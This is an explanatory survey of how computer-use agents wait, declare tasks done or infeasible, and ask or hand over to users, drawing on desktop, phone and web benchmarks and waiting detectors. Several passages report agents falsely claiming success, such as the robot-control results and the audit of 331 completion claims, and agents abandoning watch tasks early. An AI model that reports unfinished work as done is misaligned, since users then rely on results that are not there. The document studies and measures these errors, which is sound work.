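# Waiting, declaring a task done or infeasible, and handing over to the user as actions of computer-use agents

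## What waiting, stopping and asking are in an agent's action space

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A user writes a request in plain language, such as "duplicate the last two slides of this presentation", and the agent works through the menus to carry it out. Most of its actions are inputs a person would also make, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations.

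A computer-use agent can wait, declare the task done, declare it infeasible, ask the user a question, or temporarily hand over the mouse and keyboard. These non-manipulative actions change the course of a run (one attempt at one task, from the first screenshot to the end) without operating the interface. They are easy to execute because the agent doesn't have to click a precise spot on the screen, but it is hard to choose when to take them. For example, an agent fails if it stops one click before saving the file, or if it spends an hour looking for a menu entry the program does not have.

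### The loop

The model only turns input into text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else, including taking screenshots, executing actions and counting them. At the start of a run, the harness sets up the machine and takes a screenshot. It sends the screenshot to the model along with the user's request, a list of permitted actions and some record of earlier steps. The model replies with one action, such as a right click at the point (300, 540), often after a few sentences of reasoning. The harness performs the action, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again.

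This cycle does not end by itself. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues), a benchmark of desktop tasks whose action set later work has reused and extended, ends it when the model issues an action that marks termination or when the run reaches a maximum number of steps, the step budget. That budget is 15 steps. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later desktop benchmark, allows 15 steps for simple tasks and 50 for the hardest. The tests in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), which presents a training method for such agents, allow 100, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with far longer tasks, allows up to 500.

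Agents usually see only a short record of their earlier steps. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the current screenshot and the three latest rounds of the exchange. In the 2026 training work, the model receives its last three screenshots and, for older steps, only the text it wrote at the time. By step 60, an agent judges whether the job is finished from the current screen and its own notes. If an early note records a save that never happened, the agent no longer has the screenshot that would contradict it.

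Harnesses also differ in what they do when the budget runs out. OS-MAP's scoring program compares the machine's state with the desired result even if the run ended at the limit, so an agent that finished the work but never declared it done can still pass. The harness in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* counts such a run as a failure. In OSWorld-type harness code, a wait uses one step of the budget, as a click does, because the counter goes up before the program checks the type of action.

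### What the harness does with each action

When an agent waits, the harness does nothing for a set time and then takes the next screenshot. The action exists because software often responds more slowly than the agent's loop runs, and a screenshot of a half-loaded page misleads the model.

When an agent declares a task done, the harness ends the run, whether or not the claim is true. In a benchmark, a script then inspects the machine and gives a score. In ordinary use there is rarely such a script, and the user just gets a message that the work is finished.

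Declaring a task infeasible also ends the run, but here the agent reports that the task cannot be carried out as asked in this environment. In benchmarks that include impossible tasks, the agent earns the point on those tasks by making this declaration.

When the agent asks a question, the harness sends it to the user, then takes no screenshots and makes no model calls until a reply arrives. It adds the reply to the model's input. One use of asking is confirmation, where the user approves an action before the agent carries it out itself.

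Handing over goes further than asking, because the harness releases the mouse and keyboard to the user. The user performs a step, typically a login, and gives control back, and the loop resumes from a fresh screenshot. The user's keystrokes go straight into the application, so the model need not receive them, whereas an answer to a question passes through the model.

### One task from start to finish

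Suppose a user has a report open in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and tells the agent to export it to PDF and email it to Dana.

An agent has started exporting a long report full of images to PDF, and a progress bar is moving slowly across the bottom of the window. Waiting is the right action because the export is already running, and a second click on the export button might start it again.

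The agent opens the mail program, which shows a login window because the session has expired. Only the user has the password, so the agent hands over control. The user types the password and returns control.

An agent is emailing a report to "Dana", and the address book lists two people with that name. If nothing on the machine shows which one the user means, the agent should ask. If the inbox holds a week of emails about the report with one of them, asking is a nuisance, since the agent could have found the answer by looking.

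After attaching the PDF, the agent may ask once more, this time for approval to send, because an email can't be reliably recalled. The user approves, and the agent clicks the send button itself. When the message window closes, it is still a little early to declare the task done, because the message may still be in the outbox or the mail program may be about to report that the attachment is too large. The agent can declare the task done once the message and its attachment appear in the sent mail folder.

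The fifth action, declaring a task infeasible, requires a different request. Suppose the user also wants the PDF to erase itself on Friday. Writer's export dialog has no such setting, so the task is infeasible as asked. Xie and colleagues collected their impossible tasks from similar requests, for features that a program had dropped or never had. In other cases, the choice between asking and declaring the task infeasible depends on whether the user can reply. If the report is nowhere on the machine, the agent should ask where it is, but if nobody can answer, it has little choice except to declare the task infeasible.

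### The benchmarks behind the definitions

OSWorld, which first appeared in April 2024, gives the agent a real Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine, with common programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. It has 369 tasks, most of which take a person a few minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, reports that most evaluations use only 361 because the other eight depend on Google Drive. A script scores the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. Thirty of the tasks are impossible by design.

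In the original OSWorld experiments, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and human testers completed 72%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a new version in which the OSWorld team had corrected many tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the team's official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, the best score for a single model. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write and run code, reached 90.2%. Scores may not be able to rise much further. When the best scores were still just under 70%, Epoch AI judged that about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors and that another tenth or so relied on live websites that can change. A task that relies on a live website can become infeasible without anyone marking it as infeasible.

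WebArena, from 2023, is the older counterpart for web browsing. It has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates, on six sites or applications. The agent works in a running environment where its clicks have effects. Its action set includes clicks, typing and some actions specific to browsing, but leaves out actions a desktop agent needs, such as the right click.

Agents do less well on OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7%, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, though the tasks and grading were modified. Some reported figures are much higher, such as the 72.6% OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra, but these are partial scores, which give credit for each part of a task the agent got right.

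### The same actions under different names

Xie and colleagues added three actions, `WAIT`, `FAIL` and `DONE`, to the mouse and keyboard actions. Chen and colleagues kept all three and added `CALL_USER`. The 2026 training work has a wait action and a single action for ending the run. Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *InquireMobile*, built a phone agent with nine actions, one of which brings in the user.

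| Action set | Wait | Done | Infeasible | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, desktop | `WAIT`: the agent should wait | `DONE`: the task is finished | `FAIL`: the task is infeasible | none |
| Chen and colleagues, desktop | `WAIT`: about 2 seconds | `DONE`: the task is done | `FAIL`: the task has failed or cannot be performed | `CALL_USER`: the user fills in an email address or password |
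| *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents*, desktop | `computer.wait`: 20 seconds | `computer.terminate`, status "success" | `computer.terminate`, status "failure" | none |
| Ai and colleagues, phone | `wait`: a number of seconds that the agent chooses | `terminate`, status success | `terminate`, status failure | `call_user`: a message requesting intervention |

A wait takes one step whether it lasts 2 seconds or 20, so an agent with a 2-second wait may need ten steps to get past an installation that an agent with a 20-second wait gets past in one.

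The meaning of `FAIL` also varies. Xie and colleagues use it to mean that the task cannot be done. The prompt that Chen and colleagues gave their agents extends it to tasks that have failed, so it also covers an agent that has run out of ideas on a feasible task. The prompt tells the agent not to declare `FAIL` lightly, but allows it after several steps without a way out of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues removed the impossible tasks that they found in OSWorld, so giving up in OS-MAP is practically always a mistake. The "failure" status in the 2026 prompt is broader still, because the harness also records a failure when the budget runs out. Anyone counting these failures would have to separate the agents that recognised an impossible task from those that gave up and those that ran out of budget.

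Whether done and infeasible are two actions or one action with a status affects the reward an agent can get in training. Ai and colleagues trained their phone agent with a reward that has separate parts for the type of action and for its details. An agent that calls `terminate` with "success" when the correct status is "failure" still gets the reward for the right type. If `DONE` and `FAIL` were separate actions, the same mistake would get no reward for type.

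The actions in the user column differ most in what they do. In OS-MAP, `CALL_USER` is a handoff for Google logins, in which a script acts as the user and fills in the credentials. The prompt forbids the agent to ask questions by any route. The phone agent's `call_user` has to cover vague instructions, logins and payments that need approval. Asking, confirming and handing over are therefore the same action for the model, and only the message text distinguishes them.

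*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a manager, which divides the task into subtasks, and workers, which carry them out. `DONE` closes a subtask, and `FAIL` sends the manager back to make a new plan from the current state of the screen. Neither ends the run, so a log can contain several of both, which can confuse readers.

Many agents built on general chat models have no "done" action. The harness keeps looping as long as the model's replies contain actions, and a reply of plain text ends the run. A question such as "Which Dana do you mean?" therefore stops the loop just as "I have sent the email" does. This does little harm in a chat window, where the user can answer and the work continues, but in an unattended run or a benchmark with nobody to answer, the question ends the attempt.

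### The grid of errors

An agent can get each of these choices wrong, and the errors can be grouped by which choice it made and what was true at the time.

| True situation | Right choice | What the agent does instead | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested result is in place | Declare done | Keeps acting | Overpersistence |
| The result is not in place but within reach | Keep working | Declares done | False completion, a form of premature stopping |
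| The result is not in place but within reach | Keep working | Declares infeasible | False infeasibility, a form of premature stopping |
| The task cannot be carried out as asked | Declare infeasible | Keeps trying | Overpersistence |
| The agent needs something only the user can supply | Ask or hand over | Guesses and carries on | Overpersistence |
| The agent can settle the matter itself | Keep working | Asks | Needless question |

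Premature stopping means ending a run by declaring the task done or infeasible when it could still be completed. Overpersistence means continuing to act when the agent should have stopped, waited or asked. This includes clicking around on a screen that has not finished loading.

These definitions affect how borderline cases are counted as errors. An agent that declares an impossible task done has made a false completion, but it has not stopped prematurely, because there was nothing left to complete. If the step budget cuts off a run while the agent is making progress, the run counts as neither error, because the limit was too low. A needless question only pauses the run, unless the harness treats plain text as the end of the run, in which case the question counts as a premature stop.

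Both failures can occur in the same agent. The 2026 training work sorts its models' failed runs into recurring families, including "early done", where the model ends the run before the task is complete, and "fixation", where it repeats an ineffective action without changing its approach. A general push toward either persisting or stopping is therefore a doubtful remedy, since an instruction to be more persistent addresses early stopping but encourages fixation.

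Scores at different step budgets give a rough idea of how often the limit cuts off an agent that is making progress. On the leaderboard that Yutori maintains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scores 31.2%, 43.9% and 41.4% at the same budgets, and an early computer-use model from OpenAI scores 26.0%, 31.3% and 30.5%. Most of these figures come from single runs through the benchmark, so a difference of a point or two means little, but all three models gain less from the second increase than from the first. A larger budget helps only if the old limit stopped an agent that was making progress. It does nothing for a run that the agent had already ended by declaring the task done or infeasible, and an agent stuck in a dead end just stays there longer.

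Asking the user questions involves a similar tension, because asking more often and asking at the right time are different skills. Ai and colleagues tested phone agents on 190 instructions written so that the agent would need its user at some point. Existing models of the same kind asked correctly in at most 5.8% of cases. Fine-tuning a small model on human-annotated examples raised this to 27.9%, but the model also asked for approval when the user wanted it to proceed, and it completed only about 2% of the tasks. A second stage of training, by reinforcement learning, raised correct asking to 52.6% and completion to 7.9%, which still makes the model a poor assistant.

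On longer tasks, the more common fault seems to be failing to ask the user. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* leave out a fact or contain conflicting records, and a simulated user can supply the missing information. The agents tested in June 2026 tended to guess instead of asking. They also spent less than 7% of their steps finding and repairing their own mistakes.

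## Waiting for the interface

After each action the harness takes a new screenshot, but the interface may not have finished updating. If the agent clicks a search button and the harness captures the screen 200 milliseconds later, the image may contain a blank page, a spinner or the top half of a list. The model takes this image for the result of its click. It may conclude from a blank page that the click missed, and click again, or conclude from half a list that the file the user wants doesn't exist.

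An unfinished screen does the least harm when it shows a spinner, because the spinner shows that something is still loading. Many unfinished screens have no such sign. *WAITLENS* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording of a music app in which a playlist's header appeared 1.25 seconds after the action and its songs appeared 0.25 seconds later. A screenshot taken between those two moments shows what looks like an empty playlist.

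*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines the ready time as the moment when the change an action set off is complete. A screenshot taken before then is premature, and one taken later means the agent waited longer than necessary. Whether the screen is still is a poor guide to the ready time, because a clock or a blinking cursor keeps moving on a finished page, and a page can freeze for a second halfway through loading.

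### Fixed, chosen and adaptive waits

The simplest way to wait is a fixed delay, where the harness sleeps for the same time after every action. This needs no model call and uses none of the step budget, but the right length is hard to choose. Su and colleagues found delays from 0 to 10 seconds across the official agent scripts of OSWorld, so two agents scored on the same benchmark may have worked from quite different screens. When they ran OSWorld's standard screenshot agent with its usual pauses, 9.6% to 11.4% of its steps, depending on the model, involved a premature screenshot.

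A wait action lets the model choose when to wait, depending on the situation. However, each wait requires a model call and uses a step of the budget, and the call often takes longer than the wait. Su and colleagues cite an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, so a two-second wait would take more than eight seconds in total.

Waiting takes more time late in a run. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, a successor to Agent S, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Calls to the large model for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time, and a late step could last three times as long as an early one because each prompt included the history of all previous steps. Three waits also use up a fifth of OSWorld's original 15-step limit.

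Another weakness of letting the model choose when to wait is that it must recognise when a screenshot was taken too early. It will probably wait if it sees a spinner, but it has less reason to wait if it sees a playlist with a header and no songs. However, when the model does wait, the log records the action, and a checking program can count it as evidence that the task is unfinished.

Some harnesses let the model specify what it is waiting for. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a tool that pauses for a set time, until a given text appears, or until a given text disappears. One call then covers the whole wait, provided the model can guess the text. *GUI-Robust* (2025), a dataset of abnormal situations, lists a loading page alongside CAPTCHAs and lost connections. The expected response is to tell the human that the page is loading and then wait. This seems excessive, since few users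 would want the message for a page that loads in two seconds.

The third arrangement, adaptive waiting, uses a separate readiness detector in the harness to decide when to take the next screenshot, so the agent's model uses neither a call nor a step on the wait. On web pages, the detector can monitor network requests. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training environment that counts the page's open requests and returns the next observation only after a quiet period, for example 500 milliseconds with no open requests. If the page never goes quiet, the agent gets an explicit error. Older harnesses often waited for the browser's page-load event, which doesn't help on modern sites that refresh only part of a page.

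A narrower test is whether the elements needed for the next action are on the screen. The test-running agents in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) use a strict program check for this and fall back on a model when it fails. This suits a written test case, where the next action is known in advance, but a general agent usually hasn't chosen its next action yet. Counting network requests requires access to the browser's internals, which an agent that works only from screenshots of a desktop or phone doesn't have.

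### What a fixed delay cost at Meituan

Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery, hotel booking and other local services, uses agents to test its mobile apps. Its pipeline shares a pool of phones, some of them slow, so the harness waited 20 seconds after every interaction to be safe. Ikeura and colleagues examined the 468 clicks in 100 screen recordings from this pipeline, made on four low-end devices under slow network conditions. Two annotators independently marked the earliest moment when the main response to each click had appeared and gave the agent enough information to continue, and a third person settled disagreements.

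Waiting took 42.3% of the measured time, and model calls took 54.8%. The median screen was ready after 6.97 seconds, and 463 of the 468 were ready within 20. The other five took longer, so even the 20-second delay didn't prevent every premature screenshot. About 98 of the 156 minutes spent waiting were idle, because the screen was already good enough for the next decision.

These recordings come from the slower part of the pipeline. In a larger set that the same team collected from Meituan's daily tests, screens were ready after about two seconds on average, so the 20-second delay wasted nearly 18 seconds. The delay therefore wasted more time on ordinary phones than in these recordings.

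### How the detector works

WaitLens, the detector that Ikeura and colleagues built, replaces the fixed delay. After each action, the harness passes WaitLens the screenshot from before the action. WaitLens then captures the screen every quarter of a second and gives a small vision-language model the earlier screenshot, the current one, and a strip of up to four recent ones at lower resolution. The oldest screenshot drops out of the strip as a new one comes in, so a check 15 seconds into the wait takes no more computation than one 2 seconds in. The model outputs "ready" or "not ready". After two "ready" outputs in a row, WaitLens hands the latest screenshot to the agent. If that never happens, the wait ends after 20 seconds, as before.

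Just after a click, the strip holds few pictures and the page is usually unfinished, while later the strip is full and the page is usually ready. The small model could therefore do well in training by relying on the strip's length, and then fail on a fast phone. To prevent this, the team used temporal resampling, which adds training examples in which the strip's length does not depend on the time since the click. For each example, they pick a random moment from the early, middle or late part of the "ready" or "not ready" stretch of a recording. They divide the time before that moment into as many equal pieces as the strip has places, and draw one picture from each. Widely spaced pictures imitate a fast device and closely spaced ones a slow device.

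On 848 observations from testing tasks the model had not seen, the detector was right 86.08% of the time, up from 54.13% before fine-tuning. About half of the observations showed ready screens, so the untrained model did little better than chance. Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger general model, reached 59.55% and called three quarters of the unready screens ready. Fine-tuning reduced that error to 24.59% for the small model, compared with 29.47% without temporal resampling. The resampling therefore helps, but most of the gain comes from ordinary training on labelled recordings.

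The more practical test replayed 3,868 recorded interactions under different waiting policies, measuring how often each policy returned a screenshot too early and how long it kept waiting after the screen was ready.

| Waiting policy | Returned too early | Average wait | Average surplus wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20 s | 0.13% | 20.0 s | 18.0 s |
| Fixed 10 s | 2.25% | 10.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Fixed 5 s | 8.04% | 5.0 s | 3.3 s |
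| Fixed 3 s | 13.16% | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Fixed 2 s | 23.60% | 2.0 s | 0.6 s |
| WaitLens | 15.64% | 2.2 s | 0.9 s |

WaitLens cut the surplus wait by 94.98% compared with the 20-second delay. A fixed delay of 3 seconds would have cut the surplus by about 92% and returned too early slightly less often than WaitLens did, so the advantage over a well-chosen fixed delay is modest on this data. Ikeura and colleagues answer that nobody could have known in advance that 3 seconds was the right number, and that it may stop being right when the devices or the network change. The slow phones in their first sample support this, since half of those screens needed about 7 seconds.

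The rate of early returns is the larger worry. If each action independently has a 15.64% chance of producing a premature screenshot, a task of ten actions has about an 82% chance of containing at least one. With the 20-second delay, the chance is about 1%. Some early returns came from pages whose frame was complete but whose content was missing, such as a shop page with a header and no list of offers. Others came from pages that looked finished and then changed, such as one where a voucher's price updated a moment later. The detector's input doesn't include the agent's last action or what the agent is testing, so the detector has no basis for expecting a list of offers. The team suggests supplying both.

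Replay also can't show how an agent responds to a screenshot taken too early. The agent may recover by issuing a wait, which uses one step, or it may make a mistake. Su and colleagues did run their detector, NightWatch, inside working agents. A small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, monitors the screen at ten frames a second. Once the picture has been still for 0.3 seconds, the model estimates the probability that the screen has settled and the probability that something is still loading. The harness takes the next screenshot when the first reaches 0.99 and the second is below 0.5. For training, the team labelled a frame as settled if the recording showed no significant change during the following second, so the model learned to predict whether the screen would stay still.

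On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, each run three times, better timing cut premature screenshots from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps with the larger of two agent models, and cut the time spent outside that model's calls by a third. Total time per task fell by only 8%, from 666 to 615 seconds, because most of it is the agent's own thinking. The success rate rose from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. On a largely static benchmark, better timing mostly improves speed, and the agent seems to recover from many of its premature screenshots.

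### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting makes sense when the screen is moving towards a state that will last. When the agent needs something temporary, such as a notification button that disappears after a few seconds or a login code that expires, each second of waiting reduces the chance that the right action still works.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a test bed called ChronotopeGym to find out where such responses go wrong. They split each response into four events: the environment changes in a way that matters to the task, an observation of the screen becomes available to the agent's controller, the decision becomes final so that the action can no longer change, and the application receives the action. Two responses with the same total delay can fail for different reasons, depending on when the screen changes relative to the other events.

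| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | A message appears and vanishes between two screenshots |
| Stale | The agent acts on an old observation although a newer one is available | A balloon has moved, and the click goes to its old position |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the decision becomes final and wrong when it arrives | A trading signal reverses while the order is on its way |
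| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | A click reaches the place where a button used to be |

Each failure needs a different remedy. An agent that misses messages has to keep observing while it thinks. An agent that acts on stale decisions has to let new observations change an action before the action becomes final. Faster delivery reduces the invalidated cases, and an agent that responds late has to be faster from start to finish.

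ChronotopeGym runs its tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still while the agent thinks, as it effectively does in many benchmarks. In Replay, the agent receives the changing screenshots at the times they would arrive in reality, but a response that was valid at the start stays valid. In Live, the task also moves on, so the opportunity to respond can pass. One agent, in which one model plans and another locates the target on the screen, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live trials. It received the same evidence at the same times in both, so the drop can't be explained by a confusing display and came from opportunities running out while the agent worked.

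Slowness explains part of this. In one task, a notification stayed up for 4 seconds, and an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent always chose the correct target and succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial, but it failed every Live trial. In another task, the agent had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels a second. It met the deadline but always missed because it aimed at the balloon's position in the first screenshot. When the controller replaced the coordinates with the balloon's latest observed position just before the click became final, the agent always hit, even though the model call took exactly as long as before.

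Chen and Wang then compared this with starting the model again on a fresh screenshot, which is the more obvious remedy. The table shows the number of successful trials out of 100 with Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changes while the model thinks | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
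| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the first row, the original click would certainly have hit the balloon, but restarting guaranteed a miss because the balloon drifted away from the new click's target during the second model call. Restarting works after a single jump or one change of code because the new state lasts. Restarting is the closest thing in these experiments to a badly timed wait, since in both cases the agent gives up an action it could take now and makes another model call to get a newer screenshot.

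NightWatch can also cancel the agent's reasoning and restart it when a dialog or an error appears, or discard a click whose target has moved. When Su and colleagues switched off the cancelling, success on 49 web tasks with changing pages fell from 44.2% to 30.6%. Cancelling helped partly because many of those pages change and then hold still for a while. For example, a server on a dashboard turns red and stays red until someone acknowledges the alarm. Su and colleagues report that the approach reaches its limit when an interface changes faster than the model can produce one answer, because no screenshot is still valid by the time the action goes out.

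Updating the pending action avoids the second model call, but the updates in ChronotopeGym are specific to each task. A rule that moves a click to follow a balloon doesn't help with a form. New coordinates also don't help when a "buy" signal becomes a "sell" signal, because the agent has to decide again.

Waiting helps when the screen is still settling and harms when an opportunity is about to expire. Both can happen at once. For example, a booking page may still be drawing its seat map while a timer counts down on the fare. With ten minutes left on the timer, waiting three seconds for the seat map is harmless. But if only eight seconds are left and the agent needs 5.3 seconds to respond, it has 2.7 seconds to spare, and choosing to wait would use more than that because it requires another model call.

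NightWatch builds a rough version of this distinction into the harness. The harness delays the next screenshot when it detects signs of loading. If it detects a new dialog, error message or brief notification after an action, it takes the screenshot as soon as the interface has drawn the new element. This also matters outside games and timers, because a message such as "Saved" may be the only visible proof that an action worked, and an agent that waits too long will miss it.

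When the time allowed for a response is too short, no choice about waiting can help an agent. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tests agents on prompts that ask for one of three keys and accept it only within a window of 250 to 2,000 milliseconds. A model that starts thinking when the prompt appears will usually be too late. The system tested in the paper works out its possible responses while the screen is idle, then carries out the one that matches the prompt.

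### Waits of minutes and hours

Some requests consist almost entirely of waiting, such as telling the user when a colleague replies or when a price falls below a certain figure. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, a post from October 2025, reports that agents fail at this by giving up after a few checks, or by checking so often that the record of their checks fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

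The ordinary wait action is poorly suited to long waits. Even 500 waits of 20 seconds, the whole budget of the longest benchmark described so far, come to less than three hours, and each wait requires a model call. The usual alternative is polling, where the agent checks, sleeps for a set interval and checks again. A shorter interval requires more checks, while a longer one delays detection, by half the interval on average if the event is equally likely at any moment.

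The total cost can grow faster than the number of checks. If a check costs c on its own and each earlier check in the history adds h, then n checks cost nc + hn(n − 1)/2. Watching a price for eight hours takes 960 checks at 30-second intervals and 48 at 10-minute intervals. The shorter interval makes the first term 20 times as large and the second about 400 times as large. On average, the user learns of the event about 15 seconds after it happens with the shorter interval and about 5 minutes after with the longer one.

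SentinelStep, a mechanism from Microsoft Research, guesses how often a waiting agent should check based on the type of task, since email deserves more frequent checks than quarterly earnings. It then adjusts the interval as it observes how things change. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and returns to that state for each later one, so the history stops growing. Success rose from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks, though most of these tasks still failed. The percentages would fit 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the sample was probably small.

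*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test from the same group, has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email client and a stock-trading site, where events happen on a schedule whatever the agent does. In 20 of the tasks the event never comes, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could score well by reporting success shortly before time ran out.

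In one experiment, the same browser agent ran with one of two tools. `sleep` pauses for a number of seconds that the model picks. `wait_for` takes a condition in plain language and a time limit. It stores the text of the page and compares it with the current text once a second. The tool asks the model whether the condition holds only when it finds a change that the model has not yet judged. It also reloads the page from time to time, within limits. An hour with no change on the page therefore takes almost no model calls.

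GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, had the following results on tasks of up to 10 and up to 40 minutes.

| | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
| Success, up to 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Median cost, up to 10 minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Success, up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median delay after the event, up to 40 minutes | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

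The agent with `sleep` mostly slept for 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all. It cost ten times as much and reacted about 16 seconds sooner. Most of its failures on the longer tasks were early exits. In some logs, it stopped watching and reported that it had not found what it was looking for. These are clear cases of premature stopping, because the agent had correctly seen that the event hadn't happened and only needed to keep watching.

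On tasks where the agent must open conversations or job pages to find the information, GPT-5.4 did worse with `wait_for` than with `sleep`, succeeding 50% of the time instead of 60%. A likely reason is that `wait_for` monitors only the open page, and the information appeared on another. An agent that must check several pages needs some polling whichever tool it has.

An agent doesn't need to keep checking if something else can wake it. *The Agent Board* (2026), which proposes a shared message board for coordinating agents, calculates that the agent then uses only two turns, one to post what it is waiting for and one to resume, whether the wait lasts a minute or a week. This makes it practical for an agent to wait for a person's answer. The saving depends on the alerts being useful, since an agent that wakes to find nothing new has wasted a turn. The source must also be able to send an alert.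 An email server usually can, but a shop's web page often can't, so a program still has to check the page.

The hardest requests combine a long wait with a short opportunity, such as buying a share if it dips below $500. Maldaner and colleagues mostly left these out, and in their tasks an event generally stays visible after it happens. An agent that checks every ten minutes can miss a three-minute dip entirely, which ChronotopeGym calls a missed event. If the agent does notice the dip, it has to stop waiting at once and get its order in before the price recovers.

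## Declaring a task done

Most tasks don't end with an event that shows the agent it has finished, such as a reply arriving in an inbox it is watching. The program looks much the same after the agent's last click as it did before, so the agent has to judge from the screen whether the requested result is in place. Once it declares the task done, the user starts relying on the agent's work.

### What a completion claim has to cover

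When an agent declares a task done, it makes a claim about the state of the machine, but a screenshot shows only part of that state. Many programs display a result before it takes effect. A word processor shows unsaved edits, and a settings window shows a new value that has no effect until someone clicks "Apply".

| Request | Screen that looks finished too early | Evidence that the result is in place |
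|---|---|---|
| Export a report to PDF | The export window has "PDF" selected | The file is in the folder and opens |
| Change a setting | The new value is in its box | The value is still there when the agent reopens the window |
| Send a message | The message window has closed | The message is in the sent folder |
| Order a meal | The dishes are in the cart | The site displays an order number |
| Make every heading bold | The headings on the visible page are bold | The headings are bold all the way to the last page |

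Getting this evidence usually takes extra steps, but an agent that can run code needs fewer. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to brighten a dim image from a presentation and save the result under a given name. Before declaring the task done, the agent ran code that measured the change in brightness, although the harness didn't require it to. The benchmark's scoring script also checked that the picture still resembled the original, because otherwise any bright image would have passed. Checking brightness alone is therefore not enough to show that the task is done.

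The screen can also show an old version of a file if an agent edits the file with a script while a program has it open. Saving from that program could then overwrite the agent's edit. In the same study, the planning model's instructions are to close the program before such an edit and reopen it afterwards, because the scoring may check both the file and the window.

### Claiming too early and stopping too late

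If an agent declares a task done when it isn't, the user is left believing something untrue, such as that an invoice has been sent. Continuing after the task is complete may only waste steps, but it can also spoil the result, for example when a second click on a checkbox turns a setting back off.

A benchmark's success rate doesn't separate false completions from failures to stop. A false completion counts as a failure, as does a run in which the agent never gets near the goal. In some harnesses, so does a run in which the agent reaches the goal but never stops.

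Two rates can distinguish stopping too early from failing to stop once the task is done, provided that a program or person other than the agent checks the result. The premature termination rate is the share of runs ended by a completion claim in which the task was unfinished. The overdue termination rate is the share of runs cut off by the step budget in which the task was already finished.

In *SPA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of smartphone tasks in English and Chinese apps, the best agents completed less than 70% of the tasks. Its conclusion lists an accurate self-evaluator among the things agents still needed. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) uses the same benchmark with a harness that reserves the last round for termination, so an agent that finishes a task with its last permitted action can still declare it done.

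Reaching a goal and recognising that it has been reached are separate skills. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. Its benchmark, VIGIL, scores whether the agent reached the goal, and separately whether it also ended the run with a correct report. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of the tasks. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of the tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it used up its steps without reporting anything. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control a simulated two-armed robot and end each attempt by claiming success or failure. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts, correctly reported 14 of those failures and falsely claimed success in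 three. Claude Opus 5, using the benchmark's own harness, failed 38 of 75, correctly reported 14 and falsely claimed success in 13. The remaining failures ended without a claim. The two agents reported failure after only one of their 92 combined successes, so their wrong reports were nearly always false claims of success.

### An audit of 331 completion claims

Kumar and colleagues provide the most detailed count of false completions on a desktop. They ran an agent built on qwen3.7-plus once on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, with a budget of 100 steps. A preliminary check could refuse infeasible tasks before the agent started. The agent's mean score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4. A task counted as solved only if it scored at least 0.99 out of 1.

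| | Task solved | Task not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent declared the task done | 267 | 64 | 331 |
| No completion claim | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 71 | 361 |

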